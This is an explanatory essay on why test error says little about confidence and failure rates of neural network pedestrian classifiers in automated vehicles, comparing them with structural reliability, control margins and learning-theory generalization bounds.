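# Why test results say little about confidence and failure in safety-critical neural network classifiers

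## What a perception classifier does and what has to be shown about it

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. In an automated vehicle the input is usually sensor data, for example a region of a camera image, and the classes are kinds of road user, such as pedestrian, cyclist and car. Most of these classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to labelled examples rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Developers usually judge a network by its test error, the share of wrong answers it gives on examples not used in the fitting.

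The test error is a narrow measure. Whoever approves the vehicle wants to know how often the network will fail on the road and how far to trust it in a particular case. A structural engineer can calculate the load at which a beam will give way from its steel and dimensions. Nobody has a theory that does the same for a particular network, so the evidence has to come mostly from tests, and its value depends heavily on what those tests measure.

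In an invented example, a network labels regions of a camera image "pedestrian" or "not pedestrian" ten times a second. Its developers test it on 10,000 images, 100 from each of 100 drives, and find 50 wrong labels, a test error of 0.5%. This figure combines false alarms with missed pedestrians. If only 1,000 of the images showed a pedestrian and all 50 errors were in those images, the network missed the pedestrian in 5% of them.

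### From pixels to a confidence score

An image reaches the network as a long list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The first layer multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products in many different combinations, and passes each sum through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The results go to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. A network for camera images can have dozens of layers and millions of weights. The last layer produces one number for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into scores between 0 and 1:

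$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the last layer gives 3.2 for "pedestrian" and 1.0 for "not pedestrian". Then $e^{3.2} \approx 24.5$ and $e^{1.0} \approx 2.7$, and the score for "pedestrian" is 24.5/27.2, or 0.90. The network outputs the class with the higher score, and that score is its confidence score.

The scores are positive and add up to one, as probabilities do, but the formula does not ensure that they are accurate. Doubling both numbers, to 6.4 and 2.0, leaves the label the same but raises the score to 0.99. A network is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Whether a given network is calibrated has to be measured.

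The weights come from training. Developers start with random weights and a set of images that people have labelled, and they choose a loss, a formula that puts a number on how bad an answer is. The usual loss for a classifier is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the score the network gave to the correct class. If the region scored 0.90 does show a pedestrian, the loss is 0.11; if it shows a mailbox, the correct class got only 0.10 and the loss is 2.3. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how the loss $L$ would change if that weight grew slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

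$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The training program repeats this over batches of images, many thousands of times.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other organisations, separates three sources of error. The network may be unable to represent the right function, the training data are only a sample of the world, and training may stop at weights that are not the best available for that sample. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that training is also unstable, so a second run on the same data may end at quite different weights. Test results therefore apply only to the weights that were tested, and a retrained network needs its own tests.

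### Data for fitting, choosing and measuring

Developers divide their labelled images into a training set, a tuning set and a test set. They fit the weights on the training set and use the tuning set to choose between versions of the network, for example with more layers or a smaller step size. They measure the final version on the test set, which should have had no part in any earlier decision. (Much of the literature calls the tuning set a "validation set", although using it does not validate anything about the vehicle.) When data are scarce, developers can use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts, train five networks, each without one of the parts, and average the errors on the parts left out. This average measures how well the training method performs, and the network installed in the car may not be one of the five.

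A network usually has a lower error rate on its training set than on new data from the same source, and the difference is called the generalization gap. Overfitting is one way the gap can grow. The network fits peculiarities of the training set and so makes more errors on new data. Undertraining is the opposite fault, in which developers stop training too early or supply too little data, when more training would still reduce the error on new data.

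Verification shows that a system meets its specification, and validation shows that it is fit for its intended use. Suppose a specification asks the network to label every person who is walking or standing. A network that does this without error passes verification. If the car then drives into someone in a wheelchair, validation has failed because the specification left out people who use wheelchairs.

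### The classifier's place in the vehicle

The classifier is one of several stages in an automated driving system. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data. Detection picks out the regions that may contain an object, and classification identifies the kind of object, though many networks do both at once. Tracking links the object in one image to the same object in the next, prediction estimates where it will go, and planning chooses a path and decides when to brake. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021), perception typically gives the later stages a list of objects, which can be wrong in three ways. It can give a road user the wrong speed, leave the road user out, or call a pedestrian a cyclist.

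Only the last of these is strictly a classification error, but in the invented example a wrong "not pedestrian" can remove the person from the list, which makes it a missed detection for every later stage. Conversely, if the detection stage never picks out a person, the classifier has nothing to classify, and a test on ready-made image regions will not count the miss.

How much a wrong label matters depends on the rest of the system. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes an automated braking system in which a trained detector passes pedestrian labels and confidence levels to a controller with fixed logic. The controller brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian within a preset safety threshold. An engineer can inspect the controller's logic rule by rule, but the network has no such rules, and the controller's behaviour is only as good as the labels it receives. At ten labels per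 second, tracking may smooth over a single wrong label, but twenty in a row last two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres.

Some developers replace the chain with one network trained to steer directly from sensor data. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, not encourage this, because the standard assumes a stable division into components that an assessor can examine separately.

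### Why nobody can write down what a pedestrian is

Conventional safety engineering ties each test to a written requirement. In the V model, the left arm holds requirements and increasingly detailed designs, and the right arm holds the matching tests. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) tried to fit a learned component into this model and found no requirements document for it. They concluded that the training data serve as the de facto requirements. The data are therefore safety-critical, but engineers have no way of knowing whether they are complete. A moderately rare case may be missing, and engineers cannot predict how the network will handle it from a person's judgment that it is "almost the same" as cases in the training data.

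In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, Koopman gives the example of a team that trains a car to avoid pedestrians by having people in orange safety shirts stand around it. The network may learn to respond to arms and legs, or to orange shirts. Test images from the same sessions would contain the same shirts, so the test error would be equally low either way.

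"Pedestrian" is hard to define in terms that a program could check against pixels. The white paper by Delseny and colleagues starts from Merriam-Webster's definition, "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that, but "person" leads to "human", and so on, without reaching anything a program could check. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) observes that a logical formula can define a pedestrian by leg, torso, arm and head, but that each of these is as hard to specify as the pedestrian. This is less of a problem in other parts of the vehicle. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) contrasts perception with data-driven control, for which engineers can typically state the desired properties in precise mathematics.

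So in practice the labels define each class, and labelling rules differ between datasets. In nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, adults, children, construction workers and police officers all count as "pedestrian" for the detection task. The task excludes wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices, so a detector loses no points for missing a wheelchair user. The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) explains that similar classes were merged and those with fewer than 10,000 annotations were removed. For *Mixed Signals* (2025), a lidar dataset, annotators worked from a written definition of pedestrians as people travelling on foot, and drew one box around a pedestrian and a stroller together. Even these written definitions are inconsistent about mopeds, which the published table of classes groups with motorcycles and the annotators' instructions group with Segways.

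Training data can shape a classifier's behaviour in ways that the labels do not record. *PCICF* (2025) cites an example from ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of intended functions, in which detection algorithms ignored a skateboarder because skateboards move faster than the walking pedestrians in the training data.

Researchers differ on which data serve as the specification. Koopman and Wagner treat the training set as both requirements and design. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) proposes treating the test data as the requirements and the training data as the design. This division is attractive because one set can serve as a check on the other. But if the test set is the requirement, a low test error verifies only that the classifier meets it, not that the set describes the road properly. Developers often take both sets from the same drives and label them by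 the same rules, so a wheelchair missing from one is likely to be missing from the other.

Partial specifications do help. Salay and colleagues suggest properties that hold for every pedestrian, such as being under nine feet tall. A program can use these to reject false alarms, but not to find pedestrians the network misses. Engineers can also write requirements for the data instead of the concept. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, requires its data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and sets out rules for this. The training images must exclude conditions outside the operational design domain, such as heavy snowfall. This domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. No image may contain more than one pedestrian. An assessor can check each image against such rules, and can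 see from them what the evidence omits, such as two people walking side by side.

In practice, the engineers interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) had difficulty specifying perception requirements in advance and often relied on driving scenarios and operational design domains instead. They also had trouble quantifying quality requirements. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) points to a related gap in the literature, noting that a survey of ways to specify safety requirements for learned components does not address how to derive them from the safety objectives of the whole system.

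### Four claims an assessor might want

Without an agreed specification, an assessor has to begin by saying which claim the evidence is meant to support. For the invented pedestrian classifier there are at least four candidates:

1. On images like those in the test set, the network gives a wrong label about 0.5% of the time on average.
2. The error is acceptably low in each condition that matters, such as night, rain, children, or people half hidden by parked cars.
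3. The confidence score is trustworthy in each case, so that a planner can act on a 0.95 differently from a 0.60.
4. The vehicle suffers dangerous failures of perception at no more than a stated rate per hour of driving.

A test score bears directly only on the claim about average error. Salay and colleagues caution that even this guarantee is statistical, and that the error over a finite stretch of driving can differ from the true average.

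A low average error rate does not show that the error rate is low in every condition. If five of the 100 test drives took place at night, they contributed 500 images, and all 50 errors could be among them. The classifier would then be wrong on 10% of night images and no daytime images, with an overall error rate of 0.5%. *nuScenes* reports large differences of this kind in real detectors. Mean average precision, the standard measure of detection quality, was 55% and 58% lower at night than on the full evaluation set for two camera-based detectors, and 36% lower for one that used lidar. In rain, it changed by 10% or less for all three. These detectors date from around 2020, and the size of the drop at night is uncertain because, as the paper notes, night scenes contain few objects and are harder to label. Safety-critical cases also tend to be rare, so a test set that mirrors ordinary driving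 will contain few of them.

The error count does not depend on the scores either. The test error is 0.5% whether the 50 wrong labels all had scores just above 0.5, where a cautious planner might slow down, or all had scores of 0.99.

The failure rate per hour is the quantity least directly related to the test result. The classifier labels 36,000 images in an hour of driving, but these are not independent trials, since successive images show nearly the same scene and the same mistake can persist from one to the next. Whether a persistent mistake endangers anyone depends on information that is missing from the 10,000 labelled images: where the person is standing, how fast the car is going, and whether the radar or the tracker still detects the person.

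## How other engineers predict failure and what deep learning lacks

Bridges, autopilots and aircraft go into service after tests that cover only a few of the conditions they will meet. Engineers accept this because they have a theory that connects the tested conditions to the untested ones.

### The failure probability of a steel rod

Suppose a steel rod with a cross-section of 1,000 square millimetres holds up part of a roof. In pull tests on a few dozen samples, the steel gives way at an average stress of 300 newtons per square millimetre. Force is stress times area, so the rod should give way at about 300 kilonewtons (kN), although nobody has pulled on the rod itself. Because steel varies, the engineer estimates a standard deviation of 20 kN for the rod's strength. From weather records and the weight of the roof, she estimates that the largest load on the rod in 50 years has a mean of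 200 kN and a standard deviation of 17 kN.

The rod fails if the load exceeds the strength. If the two are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), their difference does too. The reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between the average difference and zero:

$$\beta = \frac{\mu_{\text{strength}} - \mu_{\text{load}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{strength}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{load}}^2}} = \frac{300 - 200}{\sqrt{20^2 + 17^2}} \approx 3.8$$

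A normally distributed quantity falls that far below its average about 7 times in 100,000, so the rod has about a 7 in 100,000 chance of failing within 50 years. EN 1990, the European standard for the basis of structural design, recommends a reliability index of at least 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, so the rod just passes.

The engineer would have to load tens of thousands of rods to observe such a low rate directly. The formula also lets her predict failure under conditions she has not tested. If the owner wants solar panels that would add 20 kN to the roof load, she can calculate that β would drop to 3.0 and the failure probability would rise to about 1 in 900, and refuse the panels without having to break any rods.

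The figure of 7 in 100,000 is uncertain because it depends on the far ends of the two distributions, where there are hardly any measurements. Engineers often describe the largest load over a period with a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the bell curve. Using it for the load, with the same average and standard deviation, raises the failure probability to about 9 in 10,000, some thirteen times higher. EN 1990 calls such probabilities notional. It uses them to compare structures and set safety factors, and does not claim that buildings collapse at that rate.

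Many collapses come from human error, which the calculation leaves out. In 1981 two suspended walkways fell in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. A change to the hanger rods during construction had left one set of connections carrying the weight of both walkways instead of one. Investigators later used the same mechanics to calculate what the connections could carry, although better data on the strength of steel would not have revealed the problem. An assessor who doubts the figure for the roof can question the steel samples, the weather records or the drawing of the connection separately.

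### Margins in control and models in wind tunnels

Control engineers also use theory to predict failure. A controller that keeps a car in its lane measures the car's position, steers to correct it, and measures again. If it corrects too strongly or too late, the car swings further from side to side with each correction. Engineers use a mathematical model of the car to calculate how far the real car can differ from it before this happens. The gain margin is the factor by which the car's response could exceed the model's, and the phase margin is the extra lag the control loop could tolerate.

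Aircraft designers often ask for a gain margin of about two and a phase margin of 45 degrees (0.785 radians). For a loop whose critical frequency is 5 radians per second, that phase margin allows an extra delay of 0.785/5, or about 0.16 seconds. One analysis therefore covers any change in tyres, load or sensor delay that stays within the margins, at least if only one changes at a time. The analysis still needs a roughly correct model, and a skidding car may no longer behave like the model.

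In aerodynamics, theory lets a small model stand in for a large vehicle. At moderate speeds, the pattern of air around a given shape depends on the Reynolds number:

$$Re = \frac{\rho v L}{\mu}$$

Here $\rho$ and $\mu$ are the density and viscosity of the air, $v$ is the speed and $L$ is the length of the object. A one-fifth scale model at 100 metres per second has the same Reynolds number as the full-size car at 20 metres per second. The drag force is also the same, because drag grows with the frontal area, which is 25 times smaller for the model, and with the square of the speed, which is 25 times larger. Much above 100 metres per second, the air compresses noticeably and the model no longer matches the car.

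Nobody knows a comparable number for camera images. A classifier may label one picture of a pedestrian correctly and another wrongly, even if the two match in brightness, contrast and the height of the person.

### Software as the middle case

Failure is harder to predict in conventional software than in a steel rod, but easier than in a neural network. In *Evaluation of Safety-Critical Software* (1990), Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan explained why engineers cannot test software the way they test physical structures. A rod that holds 100 kN and 200 kN will also hold 150 kN, because its behaviour changes continuously with the load. A program's behaviour can change abruptly from one input to the next. If a programmer writes one rule for speeds below 50 km/h and another for speeds above 50, but forgets 50 itself, the program passes its tests at 49 and 51 and fails at 50. Passing tests at two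 inputs therefore does not prove that the program works for the inputs between them. Butler and Finelli later argued that testing alone could not establish the very low failure rates that aviation demands.

But people can read the logic of software. A reviewer can find the two rules, notice the gap at 50 and write a test for that speed. Parnas and his co-authors therefore wanted reviewers to inspect safety-critical code against precise documentation, in addition to testing it.

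A neural network has no readable rules, but its scores change continuously with the pixels because no step in its layers involves a jump. This continuity helps very little in practice. If each of 20 layers can at most double a small change in its input, the whole network can magnify the change up to $2^{20}$ times, or about a million. A correct answer on one image then guarantees a correct answer only on almost identical images.

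It is also unclear what "between" means for images. Averaging the pixels of two street photographs produces a double exposure, which the car's camera would not take. An assessor wants to draw conclusions about images such as the same person a step further on or under a street lamp, and these generally do not lie on a straight line between two tested images.

### The alchemy dispute

Machine learning researchers have argued over how much the lack of theory matters. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, for a paper he had written with Ben Recht. He said in his acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that the field increasingly relied on tricks that work well but that people understand very poorly.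 Rahimi thought this acceptable for photo-sharing software but not for systems used in health care.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them. People had telescopes before a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He compared complaining that machine learning lacks a theory to criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, who helped found thermodynamics. He also thought insisting on guarantees had done harm, since researchers had abandoned working neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training would converge.

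VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* quotes one critic of the historical comparison, Gilbert, who objects that engineering of this kind used to build on natural science. LeCun's examples show that a machine can be useful before anyone has a theory of how it works, but a useful machine can still be unsafe. Boilers on American riverboats, for example, exploded so often that in 1852 Congress made inspectors test them under pressure.

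Boiler inspectors did not need thermodynamics to interpret a pressure test. A boiler that holds above its working pressure should also hold at that pressure, because conditions can be ranked by pressure from mild to severe. Images have no such ranking. A classifier that recognises a pedestrian in heavy rain may still miss one carrying a large mirror in sunshine, so an assessor cannot test the "hardest" image and assume the classifier will handle all the easier ones.

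In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods were important and solved immediate problems, and said that "math for math's sake" would not help. He thought the problem was one of teaching, because practitioners mystify newcomers by talking about how whole models work. He asked practitioners for simple experiments and simple theorems about small building blocks. These would also help with validation, since a test on 10,000 images checks only the finished network, whereas different people can check each small part of the calculation for the roof.

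### A proposed mechanics of learning

More than eight years after the speech, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, made the case that such a theory is now emerging. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics, and want it to describe how networks train, what they represent internally and how well they perform. They offer five lines of evidence:

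1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. In a network without the simple function that follows each layer's sums, for example, they can calculate the order in which training picks up the parts of a task.
2. Very large networks can be simpler to analyse than small ones. With infinitely many neurons in each layer, theorists can describe the whole population and ignore single neurons, much as the gas laws ignore single molecules.
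3. Some overall measurements follow simple laws. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a network's loss to its size, its data and the computation spent on training.
4. Theorists can separate the effects of different hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the step size and the number of layers.
5. Networks with different designs often perform about equally well and form similar internal representations. How similar they appear depends heavily on the measure that researchers use.

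The first line of evidence includes predictions of test error. Theorists replace the network by a straight-line approximation around its starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta - \theta_0)$$

Training then becomes a form of linear regression, and theorists can calculate the expected error on new data if they know the structure of the data and the function the network is supposed to learn. Nobody can write down the function for recognizing pedestrians. The approximation also leaves out how real networks develop new internal features during training, and as Simon and colleagues acknowledge, it often overestimates how much data these networks need.

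One of the simple laws looks much like a stability limit from control engineering. Take a single weight $w$ with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weight to

$$w - \eta\lambda w = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w$$

If the curvature $\lambda$ is less than $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, the weight shrinks towards its best value, zero. Above that limit, it overshoots zero by more at every step. When typical networks are trained using the whole training set for each step, experimenters find that the largest curvature rises and then hovers near $2/\eta$, which would be 200 for a step size of 0.01. Theorists can explain much of this and accurately predict the path the weights take. However, the law concerns the stability of training, so a network can train exactly as predicted and still fail to detect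 people in wheelchairs.

Deep learning's closest equivalent to a wind tunnel is the work on hyperparameters, which Simon and colleagues compare with the use of the Reynolds number. If developers scale the weights and step sizes suitably, they can find the best step size on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and use it on a much wider one, where it stays close to the best. This saves a great deal of trial and error, but it doesn't let developers predict the wide network's failures from those of the narrow one.

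Simon and colleagues acknowledge that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. They repeat Rahimi's word, writing that the use of large models "remains more alchemy than science". They tell sceptics who point to decades of failure that researchers have only recently had such successful networks to experiment on, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They also argue that partial theories can be useful long before a complete one exists.

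### Would an average-case theory be enough?

Learning mechanics aims to predict average behaviour accurately rather than to bound the worst case rigorously. A worst-case bound holds in every situation that satisfies its assumptions, whereas an average-case prediction can be right overall and wrong in a particular instance. Average-case predictions may still suit an assessor who worries about one missed pedestrian, because the reliability index is not a worst-case bound either. Engineers do not design a roof for the heaviest imaginable snow on the weakest imaginable steel, and the index gives the share of such rods that should fail, but not which ones.

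The index is useful because it accounts for the spread as well as the average, and because the engineer can recalculate it for new conditions. Suppose we calculated the same index for a classifier that compares two numbers from its last layer. On daytime images of pedestrians, the number for "pedestrian" is higher by 5.2 on average, and this gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.0. The classifier misses a pedestrian when the gap falls below zero. Zero is 2.6 standard deviations below the average, so this happens about 0.5% of the time. If a theory predicted that darkness halves the average gap and leaves the spread unchanged, zero would be only 1.3 standard deviations below the average, and the assessor could predict a miss rate of about 10% before anyone had driven at night.

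No current theory supplies the prediction about darkness. Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that deep learning has relatively few theories that extrapolate reliably to very different conditions. The law of gravity does this, since it describes both falling objects on Earth and the Moon's orbit. Most of deep learning's known regularities hold only in settings close to those in which researchers found them. Nguyen adds that researchers can inspect a whole network, because it consists entirely of mathematics and code, but the mathematics is too complicated to yield predictions.

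Predicting how a classifier will perform in the dark would also require a theory of images, just as the reliability index requires a distribution of loads as well as one of strengths. Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among their open problems. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic reply by a researcher in the field, reports no satisfying theory so far. The closest candidate it names is the single-index model, in which the right answer depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs. This model is far too simple to describe images of a street at dusk.

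*Quick paper review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, is more critical. It considers the practical results weak and says the research has mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew. It names hyperparameter transfer as the main exception, but says people could also have derived this from experiments or toy models. Its most important objection for validation is that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm a particular network has learned, let alone a rigorous tool for auditing it. A commenter replied that the poor results so far are a reason to study the data instead. The reviewer was not persuaded, because generalization also depends on which solutions a network and its training method favour.

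The objection about particular networks describes the programme fairly, but an assessor may not need predictions that specific. The engineer does not know how the crystals in her rod are arranged, and needs only a prediction for rods of that steel and size. An assessor could likewise use a prediction for networks of a given design and training set, broken down by condition, but learning mechanics does not yet provide this either. Both replies mainly concern research and large language models. A pedestrian classifier has a much narrower task, which might make it easier to analyse, although Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in many small-scale or handcrafted cases.

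A few theorems prove that certain networks must fail at a task. Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks* describes a proof by the mathematician Jesse Johnson about networks that sort points into groups. If no layer is wider than the number of inputs, the network cannot draw a closed boundary around a group, however many layers it has. An engineer could reject such a design without testing it if the task needs a closed boundary. The theorem gives no error rate for networks that are wide enough.

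Worst-case theory can provide error rates, but they are often of little use. Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a bound can be valid but numerically loose for networks that fit their training data perfectly. Zhao also cautions that a robustness guarantee may cover only a specified kind of disturbance, which may not include natural changes on a road.

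## Calculating a bound on the error from learning theory

Statistical learning theory studies how well conclusions from a sample carry over to new data, and an assessor could in principle use its worst-case guarantees. One such guarantee is a generalization bound, an upper limit on the generalization gap that holds with a stated probability, such as 95%. If a network mislabels 0.1% of its training images and the bound is two percentage points, its error on new images from the same source is at most 2.1%, with 95% confidence. Developers can calculate the bound without a test set, from the training results and a measure of the network's complexity.

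### Deriving the simplest bound

Take a single network that someone chose before seeing any of the data. Let $L$ be its true error rate and $\hat{L}$ its error rate on $n$ images drawn independently from one source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the sample makes the network look better than it is by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$P(L - \hat{L} > \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

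For 10,000 images, the chance of being off by more than one percentage point is at most 14%, and by more than two points at most 0.03%.

The inequality does not apply directly to a network's error on its own training images, because training chose the weights to do well on those images. A fair coin has about a 0.1% chance of landing heads ten times in a row, but if you toss 1,000 fair coins ten times each, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them does. Training likewise selects one network from an enormous number of candidates, so the guarantee has to hold for all the candidates at once.

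If $k$ bits are enough to describe the network, there are at most $2^k$ candidates. The chance that the sample is misleading about at least one of them is no more than the sum of the separate chances, $2^k e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L - \hat{L} \le \sqrt{\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

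Suppose the pedestrian classifier has 25 million weights of 32 bits each, and its developers trained it on a million images. Then $k$ is 800 million, and for 95% confidence the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{800{,}000{,}000 \times 0.693 + 3.0}{2{,}000{,}000}} \approx 17$$

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is true but useless. Theorists call such bounds vacuous. The confidence level has almost no effect on it, because it adds 3.0 to the numerator while the weights add about 555 million.

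To bring the bound down to 0.1, the developers would need about 28 billion images. A camera taking ten images a second would need 88 years to record them, and successive images would not be independent. Or the developers could keep the million images and find a network that can be described in about 3.6 kilobytes, enough for about 900 weights, compared with 100 megabytes for the original. Even then, a gap of 0.1 is 20 times the test error of 0.5% in the invented example.

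A short description of the network justifies a tight bound only if the developers fix the code before they see the training data. Otherwise they could train the network as usual, assign it a one-bit code afterwards, and claim a tiny gap between its training error and its true error.

### Why capacity is the wrong thing to count

The formula measures flexibility by counting every network that the weights could express. The classical measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of networks can label in every possible way. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that the VC dimension is typically at least as large as the number of weights. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network needs only 72 units in its first layer for the resulting bound to be vacuous.

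Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed by experiment that networks really can use this flexibility. They trained image classifiers in the normal way, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in a thousand classes. With all regularizers (methods meant to discourage memorizing) switched off, their networks reached these accuracies:

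| Dataset and labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% | 90 |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% | 40 |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% | 95 |

Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the networks must have memorized them. A bound that depends only on the network's design and the number of training images has the same value for random and true labels. It must be at least 90 points to hold for the random labels on CIFAR-10, so it cannot show that the gap for the true labels is only 14 points.

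With two common regularizers switched on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of its random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ images of $d$ numbers each. For a million colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 2.2 million weights, less than a tenth of the 25 million in the example.

Theorists responded with bounds that depend on the network that training found, for example on how far its weights have moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested such bounds by training five-layer networks on increasing numbers of MNIST images. The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, while the bounds rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of 2.7 but made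 the bounds almost five times larger. These networks were trained on one image at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter blamed uniform convergence, the technique behind nearly all these bounds. It requires the error on the sample to be close to the true error for every candidate network at once, as in the derivation above. They proved that in some cases even leaving out the candidates that training would never produce does not fix the problem.

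The simplest example is a linear classifier, which labels an input by the sign of a weighted sum. Part of each input indicates the class, and the rest is random noise in very many dimensions. After training, the informative part moves the sum by 4 toward the correct sign. On a training input, the noise adds about 32 more in that direction, because the classifier has memorized that noise. On a new input, the noise contributes almost nothing, so the classifier gets nearly all new inputs right.

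Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input makes the noise count against the correct class by 32. The total is then about −28, so the classifier gets every one of these inputs wrong. The reversed set is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. Uniform convergence allows the theorist to ignore only a small share of possible samples, and these must be the same samples for every candidate classifier. The reversed samples are too common to ignore, so the bound is close to 1 although the true error is close to 0.

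In a second example, they trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to separate points on two spheres of slightly different size. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network mislabelled all the moved points, even though its error on fresh test points was low and fell as the training set grew. This evidence is experimental because nobody could analyse the training exactly.

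These results apply to training without explicit regularization and to bounds that restrict the gap in both directions, as almost all existing ones do. They do not rule out a useful bound for a given pedestrian classifier. But they mean that a developer cannot obtain a useful bound just by pointing out that gradient descent reaches only a small fraction of all possible networks.

### Paying less for each weight

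The description-length formula charges 32 bits for every weight, although many weights could change considerably without affecting a single label. PAC-Bayes bounds charge less for these. The developer chooses a probability distribution $P$ over the weights before seeing the data, and a distribution $Q$ around the trained weights afterwards. The bound then applies to a randomized network that draws new weights from $Q$ each time it labels an image. One common form is

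$$L(Q) \le \hat{L}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, measures how much $Q$ differs from $P$ and replaces $k \ln 2$. Suppose $P$ lets a weight lie anywhere between −1 and 1 with equal probability, and the network works equally well with the weight anywhere in a certain tenth of that range. If $Q$ is uniform over that tenth, the weight adds $\ln 10$, or 2.3, to the divergence, whereas it added $32 \ln 2$, or 22, in the earlier formula. If all 25 million weights add 2.3, however, the bound for a million images is still 5.4, and it becomes useful only when nearly all the weights add practically nothing.

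Dziugaite and Roy searched for a suitable $Q$ by running gradient descent on the bound. On a two-class version of MNIST, they obtained bounds of 16% to 22% on the error of networks with up to millions of weights. To their knowledge, these were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. For the same task, they obtained a bound of about 3% using images kept out of training.

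Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, returned to description length and compressed the networks. Their method sets many weights to zero and rounds the others to a short list of shared values. It then counts the compressed size as smaller if the network tolerates small random changes to the remaining weights. This gave the first non-vacuous guarantee for ImageNet. The simple formula gives a rough idea of the compression involved, since its bound for ImageNet drops below 1 only if the network takes up less than about 460 kilobytes.

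The guarantee covers only the compressed network, so if the car runs the original, an assessor has a bound for a different classifier. Developers could avoid this by installing the compressed version, which would also save memory. Zhou and colleagues wrote that such bounds are generally very loose and that held-out data can be used to estimate the actual error, and they did not present their figures as a substitute for testing. In their view, the purpose of a bound is to show that a property such as compressibility matters, and they supported this with the finding that networks that overfit more are harder to compress.

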